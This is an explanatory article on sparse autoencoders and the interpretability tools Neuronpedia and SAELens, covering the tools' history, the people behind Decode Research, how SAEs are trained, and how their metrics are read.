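# Neuronpedia, SAELens and Decode Research: shared tools for interpreting language models through their features

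## Sparse autoencoders and why researchers share them

Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can browse, search and alter the internal representations of language models. SAELens is a Python library for training and analysing sparse autoencoders, the small networks that produce much of what the website displays. Decode Research, the small group behind both, has a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro Inc., a charity that receives and administers the group's money.

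Decode Research builds and operates Neuronpedia, according to the site's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). It also publishes SAELens on the code-sharing service GitHub, and one donation page, headed "Decode: Neuronpedia, SAELens, and more", collects for both. Neuronpedia's front page is less specific about Decode Research's role and lists it among the supporters, alongside the site's funders.

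Neuronpedia and SAELens are tools for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internals how it arrives at its output. Much of their design follows from how sparse autoencoders work and the resources needed to train and interpret them.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers for each one. The list at one point in the model for one token is called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The activation that interpretability researchers study most in them is the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to later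 ones. The paper accompanied a large public release of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The smallest of these models, Gemma 2 2B, has 26 layers and a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide, so reading the stream once per layer gives about 60,000 numbers per token.

Nobody can make sense of such a list by looking at it. Each layer contains a block of neurons (the MLP, or multilayer perceptron), and each neuron outputs one number. Most early attempts to label each neuron with a single concept failed. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a version of GPT-2, only 5,203 explanations (under 2%) captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's behaviour. The same post mentions neurons in vision models that fire on clusters as unrelated as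 "poetry" and "dice". Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The superposition hypothesis is the best-known explanation for why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. A feature is any property of the text or task that the model represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of possible activations. The hypothesis is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Neuron 1 then responds to both cats and chairs, which makes no sense to someone watching it alone. The scheme works because features are sparse. Few tokens involve cats, chairs and bread at once, so the overlaps seldom cause confusion.

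Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron responds to several things. A model could have exactly as many features as neurons, and so no superposition, but each neuron would still respond to several features if their directions didn't line up with individual neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this case along with features that the model represents non-linearly and compositional representations that involve no features at all.

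A more direct challenge came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had worked on the early attempts to label neurons. He now argues that the field misread its evidence. For example, one famous neuron in an image model fired for both animal faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointed shapes, and it also fires for pool tables. In 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The blogger thezvi cautions in *I Can See Everything* that the two percentages are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, and Cammarata calls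 his language-model audit preliminary. A neuron with one main meaning may also have minor ones that matter. Superposition therefore remains a working assumption of the tools described here, though a somewhat less secure one than in 2024.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing in advance what they mean. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues were among the first to apply SAEs to language models, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). A team at Anthropic did so the same year.

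Let x be an activation with n numbers, and let the SAE have M latents, where M is much larger than n. The encoder turns x into a list f of M numbers, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants called biases. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each column of W_dec is one direction in activation space, and f gives how much of each direction to add. Some authors write the encoder without subtracting b_dec. Lieberum and colleagues subtract it during training, then adjust b_enc so that the subtraction is no longer needed, which gives the same result.

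Training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of f, all of which are nonnegative, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Without the second term, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token, and researchers would learn nothing from it. The SAE could also lower the penalty without losing accuracy by shrinking f and lengthening the directions to match. Lieberum and colleagues prevent this by rescaling every direction to length one after each training step. Their own SAEs use a newer activation function and penalty, one of several variants that SAELens supports.

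As an invented example of the arithmetic, suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and the SAE has four latents whose directions correspond to legal language (1, 0), French (0, 1), computer code (−1, 0) and recipes (0, −1). The rows of W_enc are these same directions, b_dec is (1, 1), and every entry of b_enc is −0.5. The activation for one token is x = (4, 3).

1. Subtracting b_dec gives (3, 2).
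2. Multiplying by W_enc compares this with each direction and gives 3, 2, −3 and −2.
3. Adding b_enc gives 2.5, 1.5, −3.5 and −2.5, and ReLU turns these into f = (2.5, 1.5, 0, 0).
4. The decoder computes 2.5 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (3.5, 2.5).

Two of the four latents are active, and a reader would guess that the token comes from a French contract. The reconstruction misses by 0.5 in each number, for a squared error of 0.5. With λ = 1 the penalty is 4 and the loss is 4.5. A perfect reconstruction would need f = (3, 2), which has no error but a penalty of 5 and so a loss of 5. Training therefore settles on the slightly wrong answer. This is a drawback of the simple penalty, which shrinks the latents that should be active while it switches off the others.

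The example also shows superposition on a small scale. The first of the two numbers is high for legal language and low for code, so it looks polysemantic on its own. If a token were equally legal and code-like, as in a software licence pasted into a program, the two directions would cancel and the SAE would detect neither.

### Latents, features and transcoders

A trained SAE provides only directions, without the meanings given in the example, so people or other models must guess what each direction stands for. Lieberum and colleagues therefore call the learned directions "latents" and keep the word "feature" for whatever the language model itself represents. Earlier papers used "feature" for both.

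The distinction matters because the loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction but has no term for matching the model's own concepts. The two goals usually seem to go together, but an SAE can achieve the first without the second. In feature splitting, for example, a latent that covers a broad topic in a narrow SAE breaks into several specialised latents in a wider one, and it is unclear which version, if either, matches the model's own concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by Joseph Bloom of Decode Research, discusses another failure, called absorption. Suppose one latent tracks words that begin with S and another tracks the word "short". The loss penalises two active latents more than one, so training can fold the S direction into the "short" latent and leave the general latent inactive on that word. Someone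 who trusted the label "begins with S" would then make errors that are hard to spot. A narrow SAE can also miss a feature entirely. Results so far are mixed on how much these failures matter in practice.

An SAE reconstructs the activation it is given, while a transcoder takes the input to a layer, usually the input to its block of neurons, and predicts that block's output, also through a sparse list of latents. For a transcoder, the error term in the formulas above becomes ‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the layer's output and ŷ is the decoder's result. Because a transcoder approximates a step of the computation, rather than describing which directions are present at one place in the model, researchers who want to trace how one latent leads to another across layers tend to prefer it. Google's follow-up release for the Gemma 3 models, *Gemma Scope 2*, combines SAEs and transcoders, as *A Mechanistic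 Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains, and covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### The cost of working alone

An SAE is a shallow but wide network. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B is 2,304 numbers wide, according to the documentation for Decode Research's *SAELens*, and the narrowest SAEs in *Gemma Scope* have 16,384 latents. The encoder matrix of an SAE this size has 2,304 × 16,384 weights, or about 37.7 million. The decoder matrix has as many, and the two bias vectors add 18,688 parameters, for a total of about 75.5 million for one layer. SAEs of this size for the residual stream of all 26 layers have just under 2 billion parameters, about three quarters as many as the 2.6-billion-parameter model itself.

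Training an SAE also takes millions to billions of activations, depending on the model and the SAE's width, and the language model has to process a great deal of text to produce them. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for each of their narrowest SAEs and 16 billion for the widest. At four bytes per number, 4 billion activations from Gemma 2 2B's residual stream fill roughly 37 terabytes. They estimate that storing activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. They needed to reuse activations because nobody knows the right λ in advance, so they trained several SAEs with different settings at each location. Over the whole project, they saved about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) of activations and used more than a fifth as much computation as it took to train GPT-3.

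These figures are for an unusually thorough release, with SAEs at every layer and sublayer of two models. Training a single SAE on one layer of a small model takes far less work, and Neuronpedia's catalogue includes many SAEs that individual researchers such as David Chanin trained. But following a computation through a whole model requires the full set, which few groups outside the large laboratories could pay to train.

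Interpreting an SAE also takes a lot of work, even when the SAE is small. For each latent, someone has to collect the passages on which it fires most strongly, guess what they have in common and test the guess on new text. At an optimistic one minute per latent, 16,384 latents take 273 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The main release of *Gemma Scope* has more than 30 million latents, which would take one person about 250 years of full-time work at the same pace. Software can gather the passages and a language model can draft the labels, but that costs money, and every group that starts from scratch has to pay for it again.

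Training an SAE and interpreting its latents can each be done once and shared. Broadly, SAELens lets researchers load SAEs that others have trained, and Neuronpedia stores interpretations of the latents. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, counted over 60 million latents and similar objects in Neuronpedia's public data, with more than 50 million explanations, across 11 models. Even Google DeepMind, which evidently had the resources for training, relied on outsiders for help with the interpretation tools. Lieberum and colleagues thank Bloom, Johnny Lin (Neuronpedia's creator) and Curt Tigges for building the interactive demonstration of *Gemma Scope* on the site and for tools such as dashboards, the pages that display one latent each.

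An SAE is trained for one place in one model, so a new model family needs new SAEs, but existing ones can partly carry over to fine-tuned versions of the same model. Lieberum and colleagues tried their SAEs for the base version of Gemma 2 9B on Google's instruction-tuned version. When they replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, its predictions worsened almost as little as with SAEs trained on the tuned version. The base-model SAEs compared less well on a direct measure of reconstruction error.

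The argument that sharing saves compute also applies only to SAEs and their relatives. Lieberum and colleagues contrast them with older techniques such as probes, which are simple classifiers that test an activation for one chosen property. Probes take little compute to train, so a group that needs one can usually train its own and has much less to gain from a public library of them.

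## From a neuron-labelling game to Decode Research

In 2023 Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had also founded a privacy startup, asked the careers charity 80,000 Hours what he could usefully build next. It put him in touch with William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, who gave him informal advice. Lin created Neuronpedia's code repository on 21 June 2023, according to *neuronpedia*, its entry in the ecosyste.ms index of open-source software. The first version was a plain reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. About three weeks later it had become a game meant to get the public to label neurons for fun.

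### How the game worked

The game grew out of OpenAI's May 2023 research, which used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. Lin combined OpenAI's data and code with Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's collection of the texts that most strongly activate individual neurons.

Players saw one neuron at a time, with the passages that activated it most strongly, and guessed what the passages had in common. They could vote for an existing explanation or write a new one. The first round covered layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 neurons. Lin later added pixel art, leaderboards, an item shop and a second mode in which players checked other people's explanations. He hoped the scored answers would help him fine-tune models to explain neurons accurately.

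Lin scored players' explanations with a simulator that OpenAI had published with its research, because nobody knows the right explanation of a neuron. The simulator is a language model that reads the explanation and a passage, without seeing the neuron's activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the score. GPT-4's explanation of the same neuron was scored the same way, so players could see whether they had beaten it. Each score cost about $0.24, which Lin at first paid out of his own pocket. He limited players to three new explanations a day, and later to ten.

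The scores could favour an explanation that was too broad. Lin gave the example of a neuron that fired most strongly on passages containing "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best explanation is presumably "cat with a colour before it", but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher. Lin thought the method paid too little attention to the words around a token. The choice of passages probably also contributed, because the simulator worked on those where the neuron fired most strongly. If all of them contain coloured cats, the test gives no reason to prefer the narrower explanation. The game also didn't rescore old explanations when someone found a new passage that activated the neuron strongly.

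Lin has given three totals for the players' output. When he released version 1.0, after a few months of testing, he reported more than 3,000 explanations from players, over half of which had beaten GPT-4's. In early 2024 he reported about 20,000 explanations and about 10,000 "digs", or checks of someone else's explanation. His 2025 history of the site gives over 10,000 "user-submitted" explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

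One of the two figures near 10,000 therefore counts explanations and the other counts checks. The gap between 10,000 and 20,000 explanations is harder to account for. The higher figure may include explanations that language models wrote, since only the lower one is explicitly limited to users' submissions, but Lin didn't break it down.

Beating GPT-4 half the time also doesn't show that people explain a typical neuron as well as GPT-4 did. Players could vote for an existing explanation when it looked good, so they probably wrote their own mostly for neurons where the existing ones looked bad. GPT-4 was also easy to beat because its explanations of GPT-2's neurons were mostly poor, which was Lin's reason for asking humans. The results do show that amateurs with no technical training could often improve on GPT-4's weaker labels.

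### Why Lin dropped it

Lin says he made the change because the game served one part of one research question, and he wanted to help more researchers with more kinds of work. Other difficulties had been clear for some time.

One risk was that neurons might be the wrong thing to label. Lin had listed this as a way the project could fail when he first announced it, and Nanda told him then that polysemanticity was a nearly insurmountable problem. On Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, Lin told a sceptical commenter that the site would probably have to move beyond single neurons and that this was a high priority.

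The scoring method was also expensive. Lin could barely afford it for a few hundred players, and he wanted millions of people to play every day. At $0.24 per score, a million players who each used their ten daily explanations would have cost $2.4 million a day. Prices have fallen a lot since 2023, and Lin could have scored only the popular answers, as one player suggested.

Neuron labelling was also an awkward fit for a game because, unlike a crossword, a neuron may have no tidy answer. Players found it unfair when a sensible answer got a bad score. Lin could have made the puzzles easier and more satisfying, but then the answers would have been less useful to researchers.

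Lin moved away from neurons gradually. By version 1.0 the site already included about 3,000 latents from SAEs by Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs, and early in 2024 he added a set of directions that OpenAI had found in GPT-2 Small, with tools to search and browse them.

### Bloom's sparse autoencoders

Joseph Bloom, an Australian researcher who had studied computational biology and worked as a data scientist, made the upload that settled the matter. In the winter of 2023–24 he was a scholar at MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme for AI safety researchers, where Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind mentored him. While there, he trained an SAE for the residual stream at each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers and released them in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024).

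GPT-2 Small's residual stream is 768 numbers wide, and Bloom gave each SAE 32 times as many latents, or 24,576. Training one took about three hours and 300 million tokens, whereas a week earlier he had needed 20 hours and a billion tokens for an SAE twice as wide. When he replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, its predictions became slightly worse, with the loss going from 3.3 to between 3.3 and 3.6, depending on the layer.

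Lin contacted Bloom by commenting on the post. He said he had already generated data for the first 3,000 or so latents in every layer and put them on Neuronpedia, and that he hoped Bloom didn't mind. He hadn't known how to credit the work, so he had called the set RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom". The name is still part of the web address of every latent in the set.

That first batch of about 36,000 latents was roughly equal to the number of neurons in GPT-2 Small (12 × 3,072 = 36,864). The full set followed within weeks, and Lin put it at about 295,000 dashboards. This is consistent with Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page, which lists 24,576 latents for the first layer's SAE (12 × 24,576 = 294,912). The total includes some latents in the first six layers that were "dead", meaning that they had stopped firing altogether. Bloom's figures imply that there were about 18,000 of these, or 6%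 of the whole set.

One researcher had given the site eight times as many features to label as the model has neurons. Players had taken months to write 10,000 or 20,000 explanations. Lin and Bloom had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the labels instead, and admitted that the results were "not currently amazing".

Lin credits Bloom's direction for the decision in early 2024 to close the game and focus on supporting interpretability researchers. Bloom thought SAEs resembled DNA sequencing, which gave biologists a new kind of data and led them to build large shared databases around it. He argued that a genome doesn't give doctors a cure for a disease, but that some therapies would be impossible to discover without one. Researchers would likewise need somewhere to store and compare the features of language models. The comparison is generous to SAEs, because nobody can check a latent the way biologists can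 check a sequence against the actual molecule.

According to the announcement of the new Neuronpedia that spring, Lin was working on it full-time on a one-year grant and handled engineering, design and product. Bloom, still an independent researcher, helped with overall direction. They expected to build some tools that would prove useless and then delete them.

Neuronpedia later returned to neurons. In November 2026 it announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million community explanations.

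### The origin of SAELens

SAELens came out of the same MATS project. Bloom had written scripts to train his SAEs, and he explained in the README of *MATS SAE Training* that he hadn't planned to share them. Other people had told him the code was useful, so he intended to turn it slowly into "a more serious repo", with proper formatting and tests. When he released the GPT-2 SAEs, he still called the codebase "pretty crazy" and told readers they could mostly ignore it once they had an SAE.

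The need for tests became obvious within a day, when a reader noticed that Bloom had wrongly implemented ghost gradients, a technique meant to revive dead latents by training them on whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Bloom's further experiments showed that the technique hadn't worked as intended, although the SAEs were still quite good. Most of the reduction in dead latents that he had credited to ghost gradients came from using a smaller SAE. He corrected the post and promised to update the library. This is a good argument for publishing training code, because nobody could have found the mistake from the finished SAEs alone.

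The scripts gradually became a package. An early version of SAELens on the Python Package Index loads SAEs with a class called `LMSparseAutoencoderSessionloader`, the same name as the class in Bloom's post. The documentation, then hosted under Bloom's personal GitHub account, includes a screenshot from 21 March 2024, so the library had its present name by around that time.

David Chanin joined Bloom as a maintainer, and an earlier README from Decode Research names only the two of them. Decode's current documentation asks users to cite Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and Chanin, in that order. Citations tend to record who started a project, so a better source for who maintains SAELens now is the Neuronpedia newsletter *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026), which describes it as Decode's library, "actively developed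 by David Chanin". By then the library had reached version 6, which substantially reorganised the training code.

GitHub lists 58 contributors to SAELens. Most open-source projects have many contributors who only fixed one small bug, so this number is weak evidence that anyone could easily take over from Chanin.

### Decode Research as an organisation

Lin and Bloom had each received money through Manifund before they began to work together, Lin for the game and Bloom for his SAE research. The name Decode Research appears slightly later, in a Manifund application for computing costs that lists Bloom, Tigges and Lin as the team. They wanted to generate 40 million dashboards for *Gemma Scope* and had finished about 20% of them. Austin Chen of Manifund commented that he had been excited to see Lin and Bloom team up "on Neuronpedia and other ventures".

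Lin mentions in the same thread that *Gemma Scope* was already public, so the application came after its release in the summer of 2024. Bloom had still been independent that spring. By 13 January 2025, when Lin last updated Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), Decode Research officially operated the site. The three therefore most likely began using the name in mid-2024. Bloom describes himself as a cofounder and Decode as an organisation for AI safety research infrastructure, which fits the idea of a shared organisation for a website and a library that already depended on each other.

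Decode's donation page describes the project as "hosted at" Ashgro, its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor keeps a project's accounts and is responsible to the tax authorities, so a small group can accept grants and donations without setting up its own board and filing its own returns.

Such arrangements come in two main kinds. In the more common one, the project has no separate legal existence, so the sponsor owns its assets, employs its staff and signs its contracts. In the other, the project is its own legal entity and the sponsor passes grants on to it. Neuronpedia's terms don't make clear which kind applies to Decode Research, but they give Ashgro's full corporate name and mention no company behind Decode, which weakly suggests the first. The difference would matter if the group closed, because under the first kind Ashgro would decide, at least formally, what happened to the domain name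 and the servers.

### Who left and who stayed

Bloom has left Decode Research. His profile on the forum LessWrong says he runs the Model Transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and mentions Decode only as past work. An earlier version of the profile, from when he ran the institute's White Box Evaluations team, also described Decode as past work. MATS's *Joseph Bloom* confirms his job at the institute.

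Bloom probably left Decode Research in early 2025 or shortly before, and Tigges took over the scientific side. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still listed Bloom under Decode Research, though affiliations on papers often lag behind. On 31 March 2025 Lin thanked him in the same list as outside advisers such as Saunders and Nanda. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), published two months later, credits two people at Decode Research for the work on Neuronpedia, Lin as Neuronpedia lead and Tigges as "Science lead/director".

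It is harder to tell whether Tigges is still there. Chanin and colleagues don't mention him in the January 2026 newsletter, which thanks the people who keep Neuronpedia going behind the scenes. The newsletter covers a few specific launches, though, so the omission alone doesn't mean he has left. Decode Research's GitHub page lists no public members, so it doesn't show whether he is one.

Several of the people thanked in that newsletter work elsewhere. Michael Hanna wrote Circuit Tracer with Mateusz Piotrowski while both were fellows at Anthropic. The library draws attribution graphs, diagrams of the latents that influenced one another on a prompt, and Hanna has since extended it to many more models. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman develops NNsight, a library for reading and changing a model's internals, at the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research computing project. Clément Dumas wrote a companion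 library that makes it easier to find different models' hook points, the named places where tools can read activations. Neuronpedia now runs Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 and several other models on NNsight. The automatic labels depend on Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, and the early dashboards used code by Callum McDougall.

These outside maintainers reduce how much Lin has to write himself, but they have no obligation to Decode Research, so part of Neuronpedia could break if one of them changes jobs.

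### Relying on one or two people

SAELens is the only repository in Decode Research's GitHub account. Neuronpedia's code is in Lin's personal account, `hijohnnylin`, where it has been since Neuronpedia was a game, and Neuronpedia's terms describe him as its "primary contributor". In practice, this makes Lin the main point of failure for the website and Chanin the main one for the library, though the consequences for users differ a lot.

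If Chanin stopped working on SAELens, installed copies would still train and load SAEs on the same models until a package the library depends on changed in an incompatible way. New kinds of SAE would arrive more slowly, and bugs would go unfixed. The MIT licence lets anyone continue the work under a new name.

Someone has to pay for Neuronpedia's servers and restart them when they crash. Several years ago, an anonymous user ran many searches at once while Lin was asleep, which triggered a software bug and took down one of the servers until he could fix it. Another time a server ran out of memory, and Lin replaced it with one that had eight times as much. He fixed both problems quickly, and the site has presumably become more reliable since then. But its terms still offer no warranty, and a researcher who links to a dashboard in a paper is relying on Lin to keep the page online.

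Lin is also a bottleneck for new material. According to the repository's instructions as of April 2026, anyone who had generated dashboards for their own SAE had to email him to get the files onto the public site. The repository had 72 open issues at the time. Lin acknowledged in 2025 that collaborations didn't scale because they had to wait for the team's engineering time, and this was one of his reasons for publishing the code.

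That release gives users some protection. Neuronpedia's code is also under the MIT licence, so anyone can run a copy and import the public data. However, a copy starts with an empty database, and the standard setup runs one model at a time. A university group could keep the dashboards it needs online this way, but to replace the whole site it would need money for many models' servers and someone willing to do Lin's job.

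## How SAELens trains and loads a sparse autoencoder

When they wrote the guide to version 6 in 2025, the SAELens maintainers expected most users to load SAEs trained by other people and never train their own. Loading an SAE takes one line of code. Whether its outputs mean anything depends on choices made during training, few of which can be seen in the finished weights.

### A training run from start to finish

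To train a sparse autoencoder, the user first picks a model, a body of text and a hook point, which is a named place in the model. In the example in *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, SAELens' main training guide, the model has one layer and writes simple children's stories, and the text is a collection of such stories, already split into tokens. The hook point is `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out`, the output of the block of neurons in layer 0. Names like this come from TransformerLens, a library that rewrites many models in a common form so that the same place has the same name in each. Users can also train on a model directly from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, but then they must use that model's own names. In GPT-2, for example, `blocks.1.hook_resid_post` becomes `transformer.h.1`.

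The hook point determines the SAE's input size. The neuron block in this model outputs 1,024 numbers per token, so the SAE must accept 1,024. The user chooses the number of latents, which in the example is 16 times the input size, or 16,384.

SAELens then runs the model on 16 passages of 256 tokens at a time and records the activation at the hook point for every token, which gives 4,096 activations per pass. Longer passages produce better SAEs but slow the run down.

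Activations from neighbouring tokens resemble each other. If SAELens trained on them in order, each step would adjust the weights to suit 16 particular stories, and the next step would pull them towards 16 others. It therefore puts a mixing buffer between the model and the SAE. The buffer, as the SAELens guide to custom training describes it, works in a loop:

1. It collects activations until it is full.
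2. It shuffles them.
3. It releases half of them as training batches and keeps the rest.
4. It refills the empty half with new activations and shuffles again.

In the example, the buffer holds 262,144 activations, collected over 64 passes from 1,024 passages, and takes up about a gigabyte of memory. A batch of 4,096 then contains about four tokens from each passage, instead of 256 tokens from each of 16 passages.

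The next step is normalisation, because activations vary a lot in length between models and layers. With the setting used in the example, SAELens estimates the average length and multiplies every activation by one constant so that the average becomes the square root of the input size. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the average length is 149, according to Neuronpedia's page for one of the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. Each activation there has 2,304 numbers, so the target is 48 and the constant would be about 0.32.

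Normalisation matters because the squared error grows with the square of an activation's length, while the sparsity penalty grows in proportion to the length. On Gemma's raw activations, the error would be about three times as large relative to the penalty as on the scaled ones. Without normalisation, a penalty strength λ that worked well for one model would be badly wrong for another.

Each gradient step computes the loss on one batch and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. The example runs for 30,000 steps, or about 123 million tokens. Over the first 1,500 steps, λ rises from zero to its full value, because a strong penalty at the start can push latents to zero before they have learned anything useful. ReLU passes no gradient to a latent at zero, so many of them would never recover. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change, falls gradually over the last 6,000 steps.

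Where Lieberum and colleagues reset every direction to length one after each step, SAELens lets the lengths vary but charges for them, so the penalty becomes

λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

where d_i is the direction of latent i. Halving f_i and doubling ‖d_i‖ leaves this unchanged, so there is nothing to gain from it.

During training, SAELens sends its measurements to Weights & Biases, a web service that plots them. In the example, it does this every 30 steps and runs a fuller evaluation every 600. It can also save checkpoints and resume from one after a crash. At the end, it saves the weights and records the settings in `cfg.json`. The maintainers estimate that training a decent SAE for a real language model takes a few hours on a single A100, a data-centre GPU released in 2020.

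Much of that time goes into running the language model, so a user who wants to try many settings can have SAELens store the activations on disk first. *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, a guide to a rival library from the Chinese research group OpenMOSS, reports that training on 800 million tokens from the small model Pythia 160M takes about six hours if the model runs during training and about 30 minutes if the activations are read from disk. The stored activations take up 1.2 terabytes.

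The disk may not need to be so large. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), found that an SAE's quality depends mainly on the number of different activations it is trained on, and that beyond a certain point reusing stored activations works as well as generating new ones. They tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with three of the SAE types below. If the result holds more widely, some of the enormous stores of activations behind earlier releases were unnecessary.

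### What the training metrics measure

Three numbers appear in almost every description of an SAE.

L0 = the average number of latents above zero per token

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

In the second formula, x̄ is the average activation, so an SAE that always output the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The third formula uses the language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. L_model is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace them.

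The Gemma SAE on Neuronpedia's page makes a good worked example. The three losses are 2.94, 3.05 and 12.44, so

loss recovered = (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94) = 9.39 / 9.50 ≈ 0.99

This looks nearly perfect, but the same SAE's explained variance is only 0.75. Its squared error averages 1.54 per number, which adds up to about 3,550 over all 2,304 numbers. The part of the activation that the SAE misses therefore typically has a length of about 60, compared with 149 for the whole activation.

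Loss recovered is so high mostly because the baseline is so poor. Gemma 2 chooses among 256,000 tokens, and a model that gave each the same probability would have a loss of ln 256,000 ≈ 12.45. Zeroing the residual stream thus leaves a model that predicts about as badly as uniform guessing, and almost any reconstruction does much better than that. The difference of 0.11 between the first two losses is more informative. It means the model typically gives the correct next token about 10% less probability than before.

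Explained variance also depends on the SAE's position in the model. Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports that the first SAE explained 99% of the variance with about 12 active latents per token. Reconstruction is easier there because the residual stream at the entrance to the first layer contains only the token's identity and position. The Gemma SAE, halfway through a larger model, needs 80 active latents to explain 75%. Two SAEs can be compared fairly only at the same hook point and roughly the same L0, since allowing more active latents nearly always reduces the error.

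None of the three metrics measures whether a latent has a sensible meaning, any more than the training loss does.

### Shrinkage

The training guide covers seven types of SAE. They differ in how they keep the number of active latents small.

| Type | What limits the active latents | Main setting | SAELens maintainers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (L1) | Penalty on the sum of latent activations | Penalty strength | Legacy, but a good place to start learning |
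| Gated | L1-style penalty on a separate on/off gate | Penalty strength | Legacy |
| TopK | Only the k largest survive for each token | k | Legacy |
| BatchTopK | An average of k per token survive across a batch | k | Current, easy to train |
| JumpReLU | A learned threshold per latent, plus a penalty on the count | Penalty strength | Current, harder to train |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | As BatchTopK, with nested reconstructions | k and the nested widths | Current, needs some understanding |
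| Matching pursuit | Latents enter one at a time until a stopping rule applies | Error threshold, maximum rounds | For research on SAEs themselves |

Several of these types address shrinkage, the tendency of the L1 penalty to make active latents too weak. Take one latent whose direction has length one, and suppose the activation extends a distance a along it. If the latent has value f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. Every active latent is therefore too weak by λ/2, however strongly it should fire. This caused the shortfalls of 0.5 in the earlier French contract example. Lowering λ reduces the shrinkage but lets more latents switch on.

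A gated SAE separates whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires, and penalises only the first. TopK, which Gao and colleagues (2024) proposed for SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removes the penalty. The SAE computes a score for each latent, keeps the k highest for each token and sets the others to zero. No penalty pushes the remaining activations to shrink, and the user can set the L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

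TopK gives every token the same number of latents, although a full stop probably needs fewer than a technical term. BatchTopK instead shares the total across the batch. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, one with latent scores of 9, 7, 6 and 1 and the other with 3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. TopK keeps 9 and 7 for the first token and 3 and 0.5 for the second, while BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores overall, which are 9, 7, 6 and 3.

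With BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on one token depends on which other tokens are in the batch, which is a serious problem for someone analysing a single sentence. SAELens therefore replaces the rule with a fixed threshold when it saves the SAE. In the small example, any threshold between 1 and 3 reproduces BatchTopK's choice. To find a threshold, OpenMOSS recommends averaging the smallest surviving score over many batches. Because of this replacement, a BatchTopK SAE loads as a JumpReLU SAE, and on unusual text its L0 can differ from the k in its training settings.

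JumpReLU SAEs learn such thresholds from the beginning. If z_i is the score of latent i and θ_i its threshold, then

f_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

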